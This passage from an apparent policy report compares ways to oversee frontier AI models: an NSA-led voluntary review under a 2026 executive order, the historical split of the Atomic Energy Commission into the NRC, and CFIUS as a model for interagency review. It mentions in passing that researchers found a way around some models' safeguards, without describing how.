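The institute mainly argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it gave to officials. It said the government had asked for the limited release, which Sam Altman, its chief executive, presented as bad news. The administration approved a broad release on July 8. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favors light regulation, also sees a "de facto licensing regime" developing.

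These events show that the government can delay a model without a licensing law. They are weaker evidence for the institute's inference that OpenAI agreed because it feared being treated as Anthropic was, since OpenAI described the request as part of its continuing work with the government. Google gave officials early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, in July, and Forlini mentions no delay in that case. The institute grants that another administration might also have acted against Mythos.

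All this happened before the framework was finished, and the compulsion came from the Commerce Department, which the order treats only as an adviser. The NSA decides less than the order's text suggests. Its label carries no penalty of its own, so if a developer ignores it, the government has to find a department with legal power over the company, which may be a civilian one. The order also does not require the Commerce Department to wait for the NSA's label before restricting a model.

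The scheme might not work even if developers are willing to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if the criteria for covered models are too narrow or the review is too short to reveal the risks. It adds that government systems holding sensitive details of several companies' models would attract attackers. The order also provides no new money.

### Setting the standard and applying it

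Mingyan Liu makes the most developed criticism of the design in the Federation of American Scientists article, arguing that no outside expert can catch a mistake when the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it. If the NSA's test gave models too little time or too few tools, they would score below their real ability. The director would then leave dangerous models unlabelled, and the low scores would seem to confirm the decision.

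Liu's remedy is to bring in assessors from federally funded research and development centres, which are private or university-run organisations that do research for the government under long-term contracts. The article suggests four: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The Defense Department would designate those that qualify, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The model is FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud-computing services after an outside assessor examines them.

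The centres have no financial stake in the result, because their contracts restrict outside work and they do not depend on money from AI developers. They also have secure buildings and suitable staff. Liu concedes that another layer of assessment would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts.

Those contracts are also the proposal's main weakness. The centres would be independent of AI companies but not of the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs, and an assessor may hesitate to embarrass a regular client. The centres could probably catch technical mistakes, which is mainly what Liu asks of them, but they would do less to reassure a developer who suspected the NSA of bias or a legislator who wanted to see the evidence.

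If the centres had to assess every model, they would use up part of a 30-day review that critics already consider too short. They would take little or no time from the review of any one model if they instead checked the benchmark itself before the NSA used it, and again after each major revision.

Liu also proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish qualifications for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A regional power company, for example, could then check whether it was eligible. This would give NIST real responsibility in the scheme at little risk to security, because a description of who may apply reveals nothing about how to attack them.

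### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, the Associated Press reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (ABC News, 2026). The name follows a September 29 executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

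The other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, adds the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, and describes Ferguson as leading the group with Clayton. Neither account mentions the Commerce Secretary or anyone from NIST.

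The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It is to coordinate federal work on AI and consult companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public-interest groups and religious organisations.

Trump announced the group in a social media post and did not say what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) observed. Any legal powers over companies would have to come from a statute or an order that rests on one. The members still have the powers of their own offices. For instance, the FTC can sue a company that deceives consumers, and the personnel office can make it easier for agencies to hire technical staff. Clayton's office coordinates the intelligence agencies but has no general authority to regulate private business.

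The announcement left the power to designate covered models with the NSA's director. Clayton could still influence how the director uses it, because the NSA is one of the intelligence agencies he oversees.

The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027. It could recommend a larger role for NIST or more authority for the security agencies. Most of the officials writing it come from outside the civilian bodies that test AI models.

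## A civilian regulator kept apart from weapons work

From 1954 to 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made America's nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and licensed the reactors. Congress then broke it up and gave the licensing to a new civilian agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which neither makes weapons nor promotes nuclear power.

### The case for separation

People who favor separation worry mainly about one agency both promoting and regulating reactors. If an agency's leaders win praise and money for getting reactors built, they have a reason not to insist on safety equipment that would delay construction. They also control the budgets and careers of the regulators below them. In a separate agency, regulators report to someone who isn't responsible for promoting reactors.

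Secrecy is another concern. Weapons staff are right to treat disclosure as a danger, but an agency may carry the habit over to ordinary safety data. Outside engineers then can't find mistakes in the data, and people living near a plant have less reason to believe official reassurances.

The NRC (2014) credits the separation of regulator from promoter with making oversight of the industry credible. The NRC is not a neutral judge, but the AEC's history provides good evidence about promotion and less about weapons secrecy.

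### One agency with three jobs

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress found that the bomb's military significance was clear but that nobody could yet determine the effects of civilian atomic energy. The act gave the government a near-monopoly on the technology and put five commissioners in charge. Private companies could not use atomic energy commercially.

Congress reversed this in 1954, mostly for reasons of foreign policy. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, written for the NRC by its historians Walker and Wellock (2010), explains that officials feared losing a "nuclear power race" to the Soviet Union. There was no urgent need for the electricity. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors and required the AEC, which kept its weapons work, both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it.

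The arrangement was more sensible than it now looks, because nearly all the people who understood reactors worked for the AEC or its laboratories, and there was hardly any industry to regulate. A separate regulator would still have had to rely on the AEC for expertise.

But the AEC's leaders soon let their hopes for the industry affect their judgments about safety. In 1955 one commissioner, Willard Libby, called "unnecessary regulation" the great hazard facing nuclear power. A year later a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an experimental type that makes more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie near Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts had reservations, but the commissioners granted the permit, and in 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted.

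### What discredited the AEC

In the late 1960s, utilities began ordering much larger reactors. Experts realised that if one of these lost its cooling water, the melting core might break through the containment building, which they had regarded as the last line of defence. Safety now depended on the emergency cooling system, which pumps water into an overheating core.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long. About 90 percent of the emergency water flowed out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The tests showed that the AEC's methods of predicting an accident might be wrong. They did not prove that real systems would fail, because the model differed a great deal from a real reactor, whose core was 12 feet long.

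The AEC tried to keep the results quiet and even withheld information from the congressional committee that oversaw it. At the time, it was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor, and utilities were pressing it to issue licences faster. Walker and Wellock add that the AEC had already moved money from safety research on ordinary reactors, including a larger cooling experiment, to breeder development.

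This is the best evidence for separating regulators from promoters, because the same leaders were responsible for regulation and promotion and put promotion first. It is poor evidence about weapons secrecy, because the cooling tests had nothing to do with weapons and a purely civilian agency that favored a particular reactor might have hidden them too.

The AEC then lost an important court case over a new law, in force from January 1, 1970, that required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC's staff wrote an environmental statement for each plant, but its licensing boards ignored the statement unless somebody raised the subject at the hearing. The rules also kept most environmental issues out of any hearing announced before March 4, 1971. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the D.C. Circuit,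 a federal appeals court, held that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" made a mockery of the law. The judges thought it unrealistic to expect that an outsider with enough information, energy and money would always challenge the staff, so the AEC had to look for problems itself.

James Schlesinger, the AEC's new chairman, accepted the judgment and told the industry in October 1971 not to expect the AEC to fight its political battles. But by then the cooling problem had become public. In June the AEC had issued interim safety criteria for cooling systems without a hearing. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, tried to challenge them in a licensing case, but the licensing board refused to allow the challenge because a general hearing was coming, as the D.C. Circuit later recounted.

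The general hearing began in early 1972 and took 135 days, spread over a year and a half. It produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript and exposed disagreements among the AEC's own experts. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim criteria, so the public process improved the standard, although slowly.

Walker and Wellock also defend the AEC's regulatory staff, who imposed many requirements that the industry opposed. Few people noticed, because critics could always point out that the same agency was promoting the plants. A regulator inside a promotional agency may lose the public's trust even when it does good work.

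### What Congress split in 1974

The AEC's critics wanted a separate agency to end the AEC's conflict of interest, while Nixon hoped, after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, that one would license plants faster. In the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, Congress abolished the AEC and declared that separating its licensing work from its other functions was in the public interest. President Ford signed the act on October 11, 1974, and the two successor agencies opened on January 19, 1975, according to *Atomic Fission*, a history of the breakup (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

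| Job | Until January 1975 | From January 1975 | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing civilian reactors | AEC | NRC | NRC |
| Developing and promoting nuclear power | AEC | Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) | Energy Department |
| Making nuclear weapons | AEC | ERDA | National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), inside the Energy Department |
| Overseeing safety at weapons sites | AEC | ERDA | Energy Department, with outside advice since 1989 |

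The NRC has five members, each with one vote and a right to all the information their duties require. Three members make a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, no more than three may belong to the same party, and the president may remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The president also chooses the chairman and can give the post to another member at any time, so the NRC has never been fully independent of the White House.

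Congress left the promotion of nuclear power and weapons work together in the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). Its head had to be a civilian who had been out of active military service for at least two years, while a serving officer ran the weapons division. The armed forces could lend ERDA other officers, but the act barred the officers' own services from directing their work there. That rule is useful for anyone on loan from another agency.

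ERDA, including its weapons division, became part of the new Energy Department in 1977, according to notes in the U.S. Code. In 1999, after security failures at the weapons laboratories, Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) to run the weapons programme. The NNSA is part of the Energy Department and answers to the energy secretary, but other department officials generally can't give orders to NNSA staff. The department also promotes civilian reactors, but it attributes over two-thirds of its recent budgets to the legacy of nuclear weapons development, including cleanup (Department of Energy, 2025).

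Separating the NRC from weapons work did not give it the knowledge it needed to handle a reactor accident. In March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The containment held and very little radioactive iodine escaped, but the NRC spent days worrying that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. It then worked out that there was too little oxygen for an explosion. About 144,000 people left the area.

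There is some evidence that the separation improved the regulator's motives. The AEC had commissioned a large study of reactor accidents, whose final report in 1975 found the risks very small compared with those of fires or dam failures. Critics complained that the data did not support the report's summary. In January 1979, two months before the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary, which would have been much harder for an agency that was also promoting reactors.

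### Where the NRC still needs security agencies

The NRC can inspect a reactor's pipes without knowing how a warhead works, but it needs the security agencies' help when a civilian plant or its fuel might interest terrorists or a foreign weapons programme.

One such task is deciding how strong an attack a plant must be able to withstand. NRC staff study intelligence and police reports and propose a set of imagined attackers, known as the design basis threat. The public version of the rule mentions well-trained teams, inside help, bombs carried by truck or boat, and cyberattacks, but omits the attackers' numbers and exact weapons. Plant owners do not have to defend against an enemy state, which is the military's job.

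The commissioners make the final choice, so the intelligence agencies inform the standard but don't set it. The commissioners can still face pressure from industry. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took comments from industry made it look as if some changes reflected what companies thought they could afford to defend against, rather than what terrorists might do.

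Plant guards and engineers have to know the secret details, but most of them have no security clearance. In 1980 Congress therefore let the NRC protect these details, called safeguards information, without classifying them. To read them, a person normally needs a job that requires the information and a background check that includes an FBI criminal-records check. The NRC must apply the minimum restrictions needed to protect the public. Plant owners can therefore read the standard their plants must meet, though the public cannot.

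Security agencies have more power over exports. Under a 1978 law, the NRC can't license the export of a reactor or its fuel until the State Department reports the executive branch's judgment that the export would not harm American security. The State Department first asks other departments, including Defense and Energy, for their views. The NRC can still refuse the licence if the executive branch approves the export.

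In 1980 the commissioners refused to license uranium fuel for India's Tarapur power station, six years after India had tested a nuclear device. President Carter overruled them, as the law allowed, and sent the decision to Congress. The House voted to block the sale, but the Senate allowed it by two votes. Each official's position was public, and the president had to take responsibility for overruling the regulator.

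### A separate safety board for the weapons sites

The 1974 act gave the NRC authority over a few government facilities, such as some waste stores and demonstration reactors, but not over the weapons plants. ERDA, and later the Energy Department, still judged the safety of its own weapons production, so the old conflict of interest remained in the work where secrecy made it hardest to see.

By 1988 safety problems had shut down the department's main plutonium reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, and its reactors at Savannah River, in South Carolina. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster had also made Congress more worried about ageing government reactors. In September 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has five expert members and can inspect weapons sites and read classified records.

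The board can't fine anyone or close a plant. It sends recommendations to the Energy Secretary, who normally has 45 days to accept or reject them and must give reasons for a rejection. The board publishes its recommendations except for classified parts. This form of consultation is much stronger than a private request for comments, and it shows that an outsider can examine secret work without taking control of it. The drawback is that a determined secretary can refuse the recommendations.

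### Whether the separation lasts

Wellock and Boyle report that the NRC survived attempts to dismantle it in the early 1980s. The more serious challenge in recent years has been to its purpose and independence.

Many supporters of nuclear power think that a regulator responsible only for safety will be too cautious, because the public blames it for accidents but not for plants that are never built. Congress partly accepted this argument in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which required the NRC to revise its mission statement so that its work would not unnecessarily limit civilian nuclear energy.

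President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. He told the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its rules, as part of a plan to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050. The order says that only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. High building costs and cheap natural gas explain part of that record, so it is weaker evidence of excessive caution than it appears.

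The order also creates a faster route for designs that the Defense or Energy Department has already tested, and tells the NRC not to revisit risks those departments have addressed. This could avoid pointless repetition, but it also means a civilian regulator must partly rely on the safety judgment of a promoter or a military customer, which Congress tried to end in 1974. The NRC kept working on the order's tasks even when its funding lapsed and normal operations stopped, according to a notice on its website.

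Trump also increased his control over independent regulators. In February 2025 he ordered independent agencies to send their significant draft rules to the White House for review. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the NRC. Hanson said the dismissal was without cause and contrary to law.

A year later the Supreme Court largely sided with the president in a case about another agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on June 29, 2026, the court struck down the law that protected FTC members from dismissal without cause and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent on which independent commissions had relied.

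Chief Justice John Roberts presented the ruling as a gain for accountability. If officials who enforce the law answer to the president, voters know whom to blame for those officials' actions. The argument is reasonable, but an election is a poor way to correct one unsafe licence. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies that oversee energy* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reported that Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence from party politics.

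The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* notes that the ruling addressed only the FTC, but considers similar clauses at other agencies to be on "precarious legal footing". The NRC's clause lists the same three grounds for removal as the FTC's. The NRC also writes binding rules, grants licences and punishes violations, all of which look like executive power, so its members' protection would probably fail in court. The justices left open possible exceptions such as the Federal Reserve, but none obviously fits a reactor regulator.

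The president may also be able to fire staff below the commissioners. NPR's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure* reports that nobody yet knows how far down the ranks this power extends. One conservative lawyer told NPR that a president could fire even apolitical scientists and nuclear weapons specialists.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission remains separate from the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power. It has its own legal duties, staff and budget, and the Energy Secretary still can't order it to license a reactor. But the president can now probably dismiss the leaders of both agencies, so this separation offers little protection when it is the president who wants more reactors.

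### How far the split suits AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that he would create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability, with the power to take a licence away. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body that September. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) object that the cost of building a given model keeps falling, so a licensing agency would have to watch ever more developers, and that companies that already had licences would gain power over the market.

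They are right that AI differs from nuclear power. A reactor needs a site, years of construction and uranium that inspectors can count. Once a developer has released a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and revoking the developer's licence won't get the copies back.

For this design, the most important difference between nuclear power and AI is that a reactor and a warhead are separate objects, while a single AI model can serve both civilian and military purposes. The NRC can license a reactor without studying warheads. An AI regulator has to ask what a model could do as a weapon, which the NSA also wants to know. If Congress kept the regulator entirely away from security agencies, the regulator would not know about the dangers it was supposed to judge.

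AI oversight therefore resembles the NRC's work on plant attacks and exports more than its ordinary reactor licensing. The design basis threat is an especially useful precedent because security agencies supply intelligence, a civilian body sets the standard, and the companies that must meet it can read the secret part. Developers can't read the NSA's threshold for AI models, but an equivalent of safeguards information could let their vetted staff read enough of it to prepare.

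The lesson about promotion applies more directly to AI. The Commerce Department houses the civilian testing centre and also runs a programme, ordered by Trump in July 2025, to sell American AI abroad. In 2025 the department gave the centre duties that included guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. A frank report from the centre about a dangerous American model could hurt the sales the department is promoting.

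The parallel with the AEC is close, but the centre can't grant or refuse a licence, so it can't approve a dangerous model as the AEC could a reactor. The risk is that it will test or publish too little. The pause in its public reports fits that concern, although nobody has shown that officials ordered the pause to protect sales.

Moving the centre to another department would help only if that department had no similar interest. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a testing programme in the Energy Department, whose laboratories have excellent computers and experience with classified work. But the department also makes nuclear weapons and uses AI in its own research, so it would be both tester and customer. A separate agency would avoid this conflict and could still borrow the laboratories' staff and equipment for particular tests.

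An independent civilian regulator would need far more people than the present AI centre employs. In 1974 Congress could move a licensing staff with 20 years of experience from the Atomic Energy Commission to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The AI centre has a small budget and no experience of licensing. If Congress made it independent without giving it more money, it would depend on developers and security agencies for most of its information.

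## A joint committee under a civilian chair

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), chaired by the Secretary of the Treasury, brings civilian and security departments together. When a foreign company wants to buy an American one, nine departments and White House offices judge the deal jointly.

### The case for a committee

The main argument for a committee is that no single department has all the information needed to judge the risk. Suppose a foreign company wants to buy a maker of radar parts. The Defense Department knows which weapons contain the parts, the Commerce Department knows whether another American firm could make them, and the Justice Department may know that the FBI is investigating the buyer. If each department reviewed the deal alone, the buyer might satisfy all three.

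Supporters want a finance ministry in the chair because security officials are blamed for approving a sale that lets spies into a telephone network, but not for rejecting an investor who would have built a factory. The Treasury, by contrast, wants foreign investment to continue. When Congress last overhauled the law, in 2018, it cited an estimate that foreign investment accounted for 12 million American jobs, or 8.5 percent of the labour force. *CFIUS and America First Investment* (Heifetz and Grotto, 2025) describes the process as meant both to keep sensitive technology from hostile buyers and to attract desirable investment.

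The security departments in CFIUS are more independent than the safety staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted reactors and neglected their safety. The AEC's safety staff worked for the commissioners who wanted the reactors built, while the security departments in CFIUS don't work for the Treasury. If the Defense Department thinks the Treasury is too eager to approve a sale, it can force a longer investigation, and a disagreement that the members can't settle goes to the president.

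### From filing to decision

Most companies file voluntarily, because clearance gives them a "safe harbor": the government will not reopen the deal unless someone misled the committee or seriously broke a condition. Companies must file some deals, such as those that give a foreign government a substantial interest in an American business with sensitive technology or data. The committee can also review deals that nobody filed.

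The committee's full members are the Departments of the Treasury, Defense, State, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, along with the US Trade Representative and the White House science office. The Agriculture Department joins for deals that concern farming. The Labor Department and the Director of National Intelligence are non-voting members.

The Treasury Secretary names one or more lead agencies for each deal. The Treasury usually works with a co-lead that knows the business, such as the Energy Department for a power company. Other members can make their own inquiries, but they must talk to the companies through the lead agency or with it present. In 2025 the Treasury also set up its own office of scientists and engineers.

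The Director of National Intelligence analyses the threat, drawing on all the relevant intelligence agencies, and must point out gaps in what they know. Under the U.S. Code, the director has no other policy role on the committee, so the official who supplies the secret evidence doesn't help decide how to respond. This separation is incomplete, because the Defense Department, which includes intelligence agencies such as the NSA, has a vote.

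| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The committee comments on a full filing, called a notice, or accepts it | 10 business days, if the companies agree that the law covers their deal |
| The committee responds to a short filing, called a declaration | 30 days |
| The Director of National Intelligence delivers the threat analysis | 30 days after the committee accepts the notice |
| Review | 45 days after acceptance |
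| Investigation, if needed | 45 more days |
| Extension in extraordinary circumstances | 15 days, once only |
| The president's decision | 15 days |

A notice can therefore take up to 120 days after acceptance. The clock stops when the government runs out of money and shuts down.

A single member can force an investigation by telling the chair that the deal poses an unresolved threat to national security. Deals that involve foreign-government control, and some that involve critical infrastructure, go to an investigation automatically. The Treasury and the lead agency can waive an automatic investigation only if their secretaries or deputy secretaries jointly decide that the deal will do no harm.

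When the committee clears a deal, the Treasury and the lead agency must both certify to Congress that no national-security concern remains unresolved. They can delegate the signature, but no lower than an assistant secretary. A senior official from each department therefore signs the certification, which makes it harder for either department to blame the other later.

The case goes to the president if the committee recommends blocking the deal, asks for a presidential decision or can't agree. The committee couldn't agree on Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel, for example. To block a deal, the president must find credible evidence that the foreign buyer might harm national security. The president must also find that other laws, apart from the one on economic emergencies, are inadequate to protect it. Courts can't review those findings, although in *Ralls v. CFIUS* an appeals court ruled that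 companies have a right to see the unclassified evidence.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Before the committee imposes conditions or refers a deal to the president, it must analyse the buyer's intent and ability to cause harm (the threat), the features of the American business that would let the buyer do so (the vulnerability), and the damage to national security that could follow (the consequence).

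Imagine that Halden, a company partly owned by a foreign government, wants to buy Prairie Controls, a Kansas firm whose software opens and closes valves at 400 American water utilities. The intelligence agencies report that Halden's government has broken into water systems elsewhere and can order companies to help its spies, so the threat is high. The vulnerability is also high, because Prairie's engineers can log in to every customer's system to install updates. The consequence would be serious, because a malicious update could cut off water to several cities and a naval base, and the largest utilities couldn't quickly switch to manual control.

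Changing any one of these facts would change the result. A Canadian pension fund could buy the same firm with little trouble, because it would pose little threat. Halden could probably buy a firm that only printed water bills, because it would gain no control over the valves. If Prairie's customers were a few golf courses, even a successful attack would hardly matter to national security.

In the original case, the Department of Homeland Security, as co-lead, might propose that only approved Americans log in to the utilities' systems and that an outside auditor check every update. These conditions would reduce the vulnerability without changing Halden's intentions. The Defense Department might object that an auditor could miss a few hostile lines in a large update. The committee would then have to decide whether anyone could verify compliance, because the law forbids it to enter an agreement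 it does not expect to work. If the members found no adequate conditions, Halden would have to give up the purchase or risk having the president block it.

The three headings require officials to say what they are worried about, which also makes it easier to choose a condition that addresses that worry. The headings do not define how much risk is too much.

### Conditions, monitoring and penalties

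A mitigation agreement is a set of binding conditions that companies accept so a deal can go ahead despite a security concern. Before a department proposes one, it must give the committee a written statement of the risk and of the measures it considers reasonably necessary. The committee must approve the measures before the lead agency negotiates them.

The conditions can be intrusive. According to CFIUS, those it adopted in 2025 included keeping certain operations in the United States, separating computer networks, restricting contact between the American business and its foreign investor, and appointing a government-approved security officer. Some companies had to promise to keep supplying the government for a set period.

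Agencies then have to check that the companies comply, often for years. Since 2019 the Treasury has assigned itself and at least one other agency to monitor each agreement. At the end of 2025 the committee was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. Its agencies made 40 site visits that year, down from 79 in 2024, according to Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*. The long government shutdown may explain part of the fall, but the committee also needs more inspectors as it adds agreements.

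If a company breaks an agreement, the committee can fine it, ask a court for an order or make it file its other covered deals for up to five years. The committee can also reopen the original deal if the breach is serious and nothing else can fix it. Many breaches lead to no fine, but the committee imposed five fines in 2024. According to the Compute Law Blog, the largest fine so far is $60 million, and the government's first court case to enforce a divestment order dates from February 2026.

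### What the committee did in 2025

The newest annual report to Congress, which CFIUS released in August 2026, covers 207 notices and 140 declarations.

| | 2025 | 2016 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | 207 | 2,263 |
| Investigations | 114 | 1,261 |
| Notices withdrawn | 61 | 555 |
| Presidential decisions | 2 | 9 |

The committee cleared about two-thirds of the deals within the first 30 or 45 days. It applied mitigation or conditions to 25 notices, or 12 percent. Only 15 of these ended in an agreement that let the deal proceed. Most of the others involved temporary protections, abandoned deals or presidential orders.

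Presidents rarely block deals, but a deal can fail without being blocked. In 2025 the companies behind seven notices abandoned their deals after the committee either found no adequate conditions or proposed conditions they would not accept. President Trump blocked two more deals. Nobody can count the buyers who never made an offer because they expected a refusal, so these figures can't show whether the Treasury's influence makes the committee lenient.

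Reviews can also run past the time limits, because the clock restarts when a company withdraws and refiles its notice. Companies did this with 51 notices, usually because they needed longer to consider the committee's terms. Chinese investors filed the most notices but weren't among the top three when CFIUS counted each deal only once, which suggests that they refiled unusually often.

The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026) thinks companies face a greater risk of a bad result than at any time since the 2018 reform, citing more abandoned deals and four presidential decisions in two years. Another firm, Clifford Chance, is more cautious, and its *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes some of the rise in refilings and extensions to the shutdown, which disrupted the committee for about a month and a half.

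### How its powers grew

President Ford created the committee by executive order in 1975. It could study foreign investment and give advice, but it had no power to stop a purchase.

That became a problem in 1987, when the Japanese company Fujitsu tried to buy Fairchild Semiconductor, an American chipmaker that already had a French owner. Fujitsu gave up under political pressure. Abdelhady recounts in *Nippon U.S. Steel Test Presidential Power to Block Investment* that opponents of the sale still complained that the government had no legal way to block it. In 1988 Congress gave the president that power. Under the 2006 U.S. Code, officials had 30 days to decide whether to investigate and another 45 to finish.

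In 2006 a company owned by the government of Dubai bought a business that ran terminals at several American ports. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) had cleared the sale, and many members of Congress were furious. The Congressional Research Service (2006) listed bills to keep foreigners out of the ports, to create an intelligence subcommittee within CFIUS, and to replace CFIUS with a new committee under the Secretary of Homeland Security.

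In 2007, legislators thought the Treasury had been too relaxed as chair, but they compromised by keeping it in that role and strengthening the other members. Congress wrote the committee into law, required the intelligence analysis, and made the lead agency certify each clearance along with the Treasury.

The 2018 law let the committee also review some investments that give a foreigner access or influence without control, and land deals near military bases. It lengthened the review from 30 to 45 days and introduced the short declaration. The committee was already stretched, since its caseload had grown by 55 percent between 2011 and 2016 while its staff had grown by only 11 percent.

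A committee that can address almost any security risk tends to attract problems that belong elsewhere. In testimony to a congressional commission, Kilcrease (2023) recommended a stronger legal check on possible "mission creep". She also urged Congress to pass laws on data privacy and security, so that the committee would handle fewer risks that were only indirectly related to foreign investment.

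### Proposals for reviewing frontier models

CFIUS can already examine a foreign stake in an AI company, and President Biden told it in 2022 to pay attention to AI. But when an American developer releases a new model, there is no deal for CFIUS to review. Several proposals would have the government review the model instead.

Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues made the most explicit attempt to copy CFIUS when they introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in December 2024. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to evaluate models before deployment. MeriTalk's *Senate Bill Seeks to Create AI Safety Review Office in Commerce* reported that these evaluations would resemble those of CFIUS.

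The bill covered models that were available to American users, trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and either general-purpose or designed for work in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking. Deployment meant providing access to a model outside the developer's custody, including by releasing it openly. The Commerce Secretary would have suggested changes to the definition of covered models at least every two years, which is slow for this technology.

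The office would have been less of a joint body than CFIUS because other agencies would not have been members. It would have worked "in coordination with" eight agencies, including the NSA, and each would have lent it at least one employee for at least a year. This would have brought in people who already had clearances. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

In May 2026 the White House considered an interagency review of AI models before their public release. The James Madison Institute relayed a New York Times report that the NSA and the National Cyber Director's office would see the models first. The institute objected that the government would effectively have to approve each release. Trump instead signed Executive Order 14409, which contains the voluntary scheme.

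*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a single independent agency with CAISI (now CAISSI), the civilian testing centre, as its technical core. The agency would review frontier models for 30 days before release. If a credible and acute threat emerged after release, it would carry out a 72-hour emergency review. That review could lead to temporary restrictions, and the agency would have to give its full reasons within 30 days. It could require a repair, limit who uses the model or, in the worst cases, issue an emergency order.

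Rasser's main evidence is the export controls that the Commerce Department placed on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The episode reportedly began when Amazon's researchers found a way around the models' safeguards and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. The controls applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic shut the models down for everyone, and the public couldn't use Fable 5 for 18 days. Anthropic said the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

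CFIUS's rules might have helped here. A department that wanted to restrict the models would first have had to explain the risk in writing to the other members, who could have suggested something milder. Anthropic might still not have seen the explanation, because such statements go only to the committee.

Other proposals are not based on CFIUS. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) discusses a plan by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body like the one through which American brokers regulate themselves. Anthropic favors testing similar to aviation safety checks, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute criticizes OpenAI's plan for leaving the measurement methods and thresholds vague. A CFIUS for AI would have the same problem, because a committee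 can't judge a model well without a good test.

### Where the comparison breaks down

CFIUS judges a deal at one moment, but a model keeps changing. Suppose a committee clears a model in March. In May the developer connects it to new software tools, and in June a user finds a way around its safeguards. The committee could no longer rely on its March decision. It would miss some of the most important changes if it never reviewed updates, but reviewing every one would soon overwhelm it.

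Rasser's 72-hour emergency review is a partial answer. Developers spend months testing their own models, but he argues that 72 hours could be enough because the agency would only be checking one specific claim against results from its first review. That is plausible for a newly reported weakness in the safeguards, but the review would work less well for an ability that the first one had missed, because there would be no earlier result to compare it with.

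Another option, modeled on CFIUS's mitigation agreements, is to let a developer release a model on condition that it reports new tools, keeps records of misuse and lets inspectors in. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) goes further and recommends regulating a developer's activities as a whole, including how it protects its technical secrets and guards against sabotage by insiders. This would also cover a powerful model that a company used only internally, which the Senate bill's definition of deployment left out. Neither approach would help much once a developer had released a model's weights, because it can't recall them.

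A harder problem is that there is no foreign buyer. In a CFIUS case, the intelligence agencies investigate a particular buyer, but anyone might use a public model. The agencies could describe what known enemies would do with the model, but they could not say who would have it. The president's power to block a deal also depends on a finding about a foreign person, so Congress would need to create a new power over American developers.

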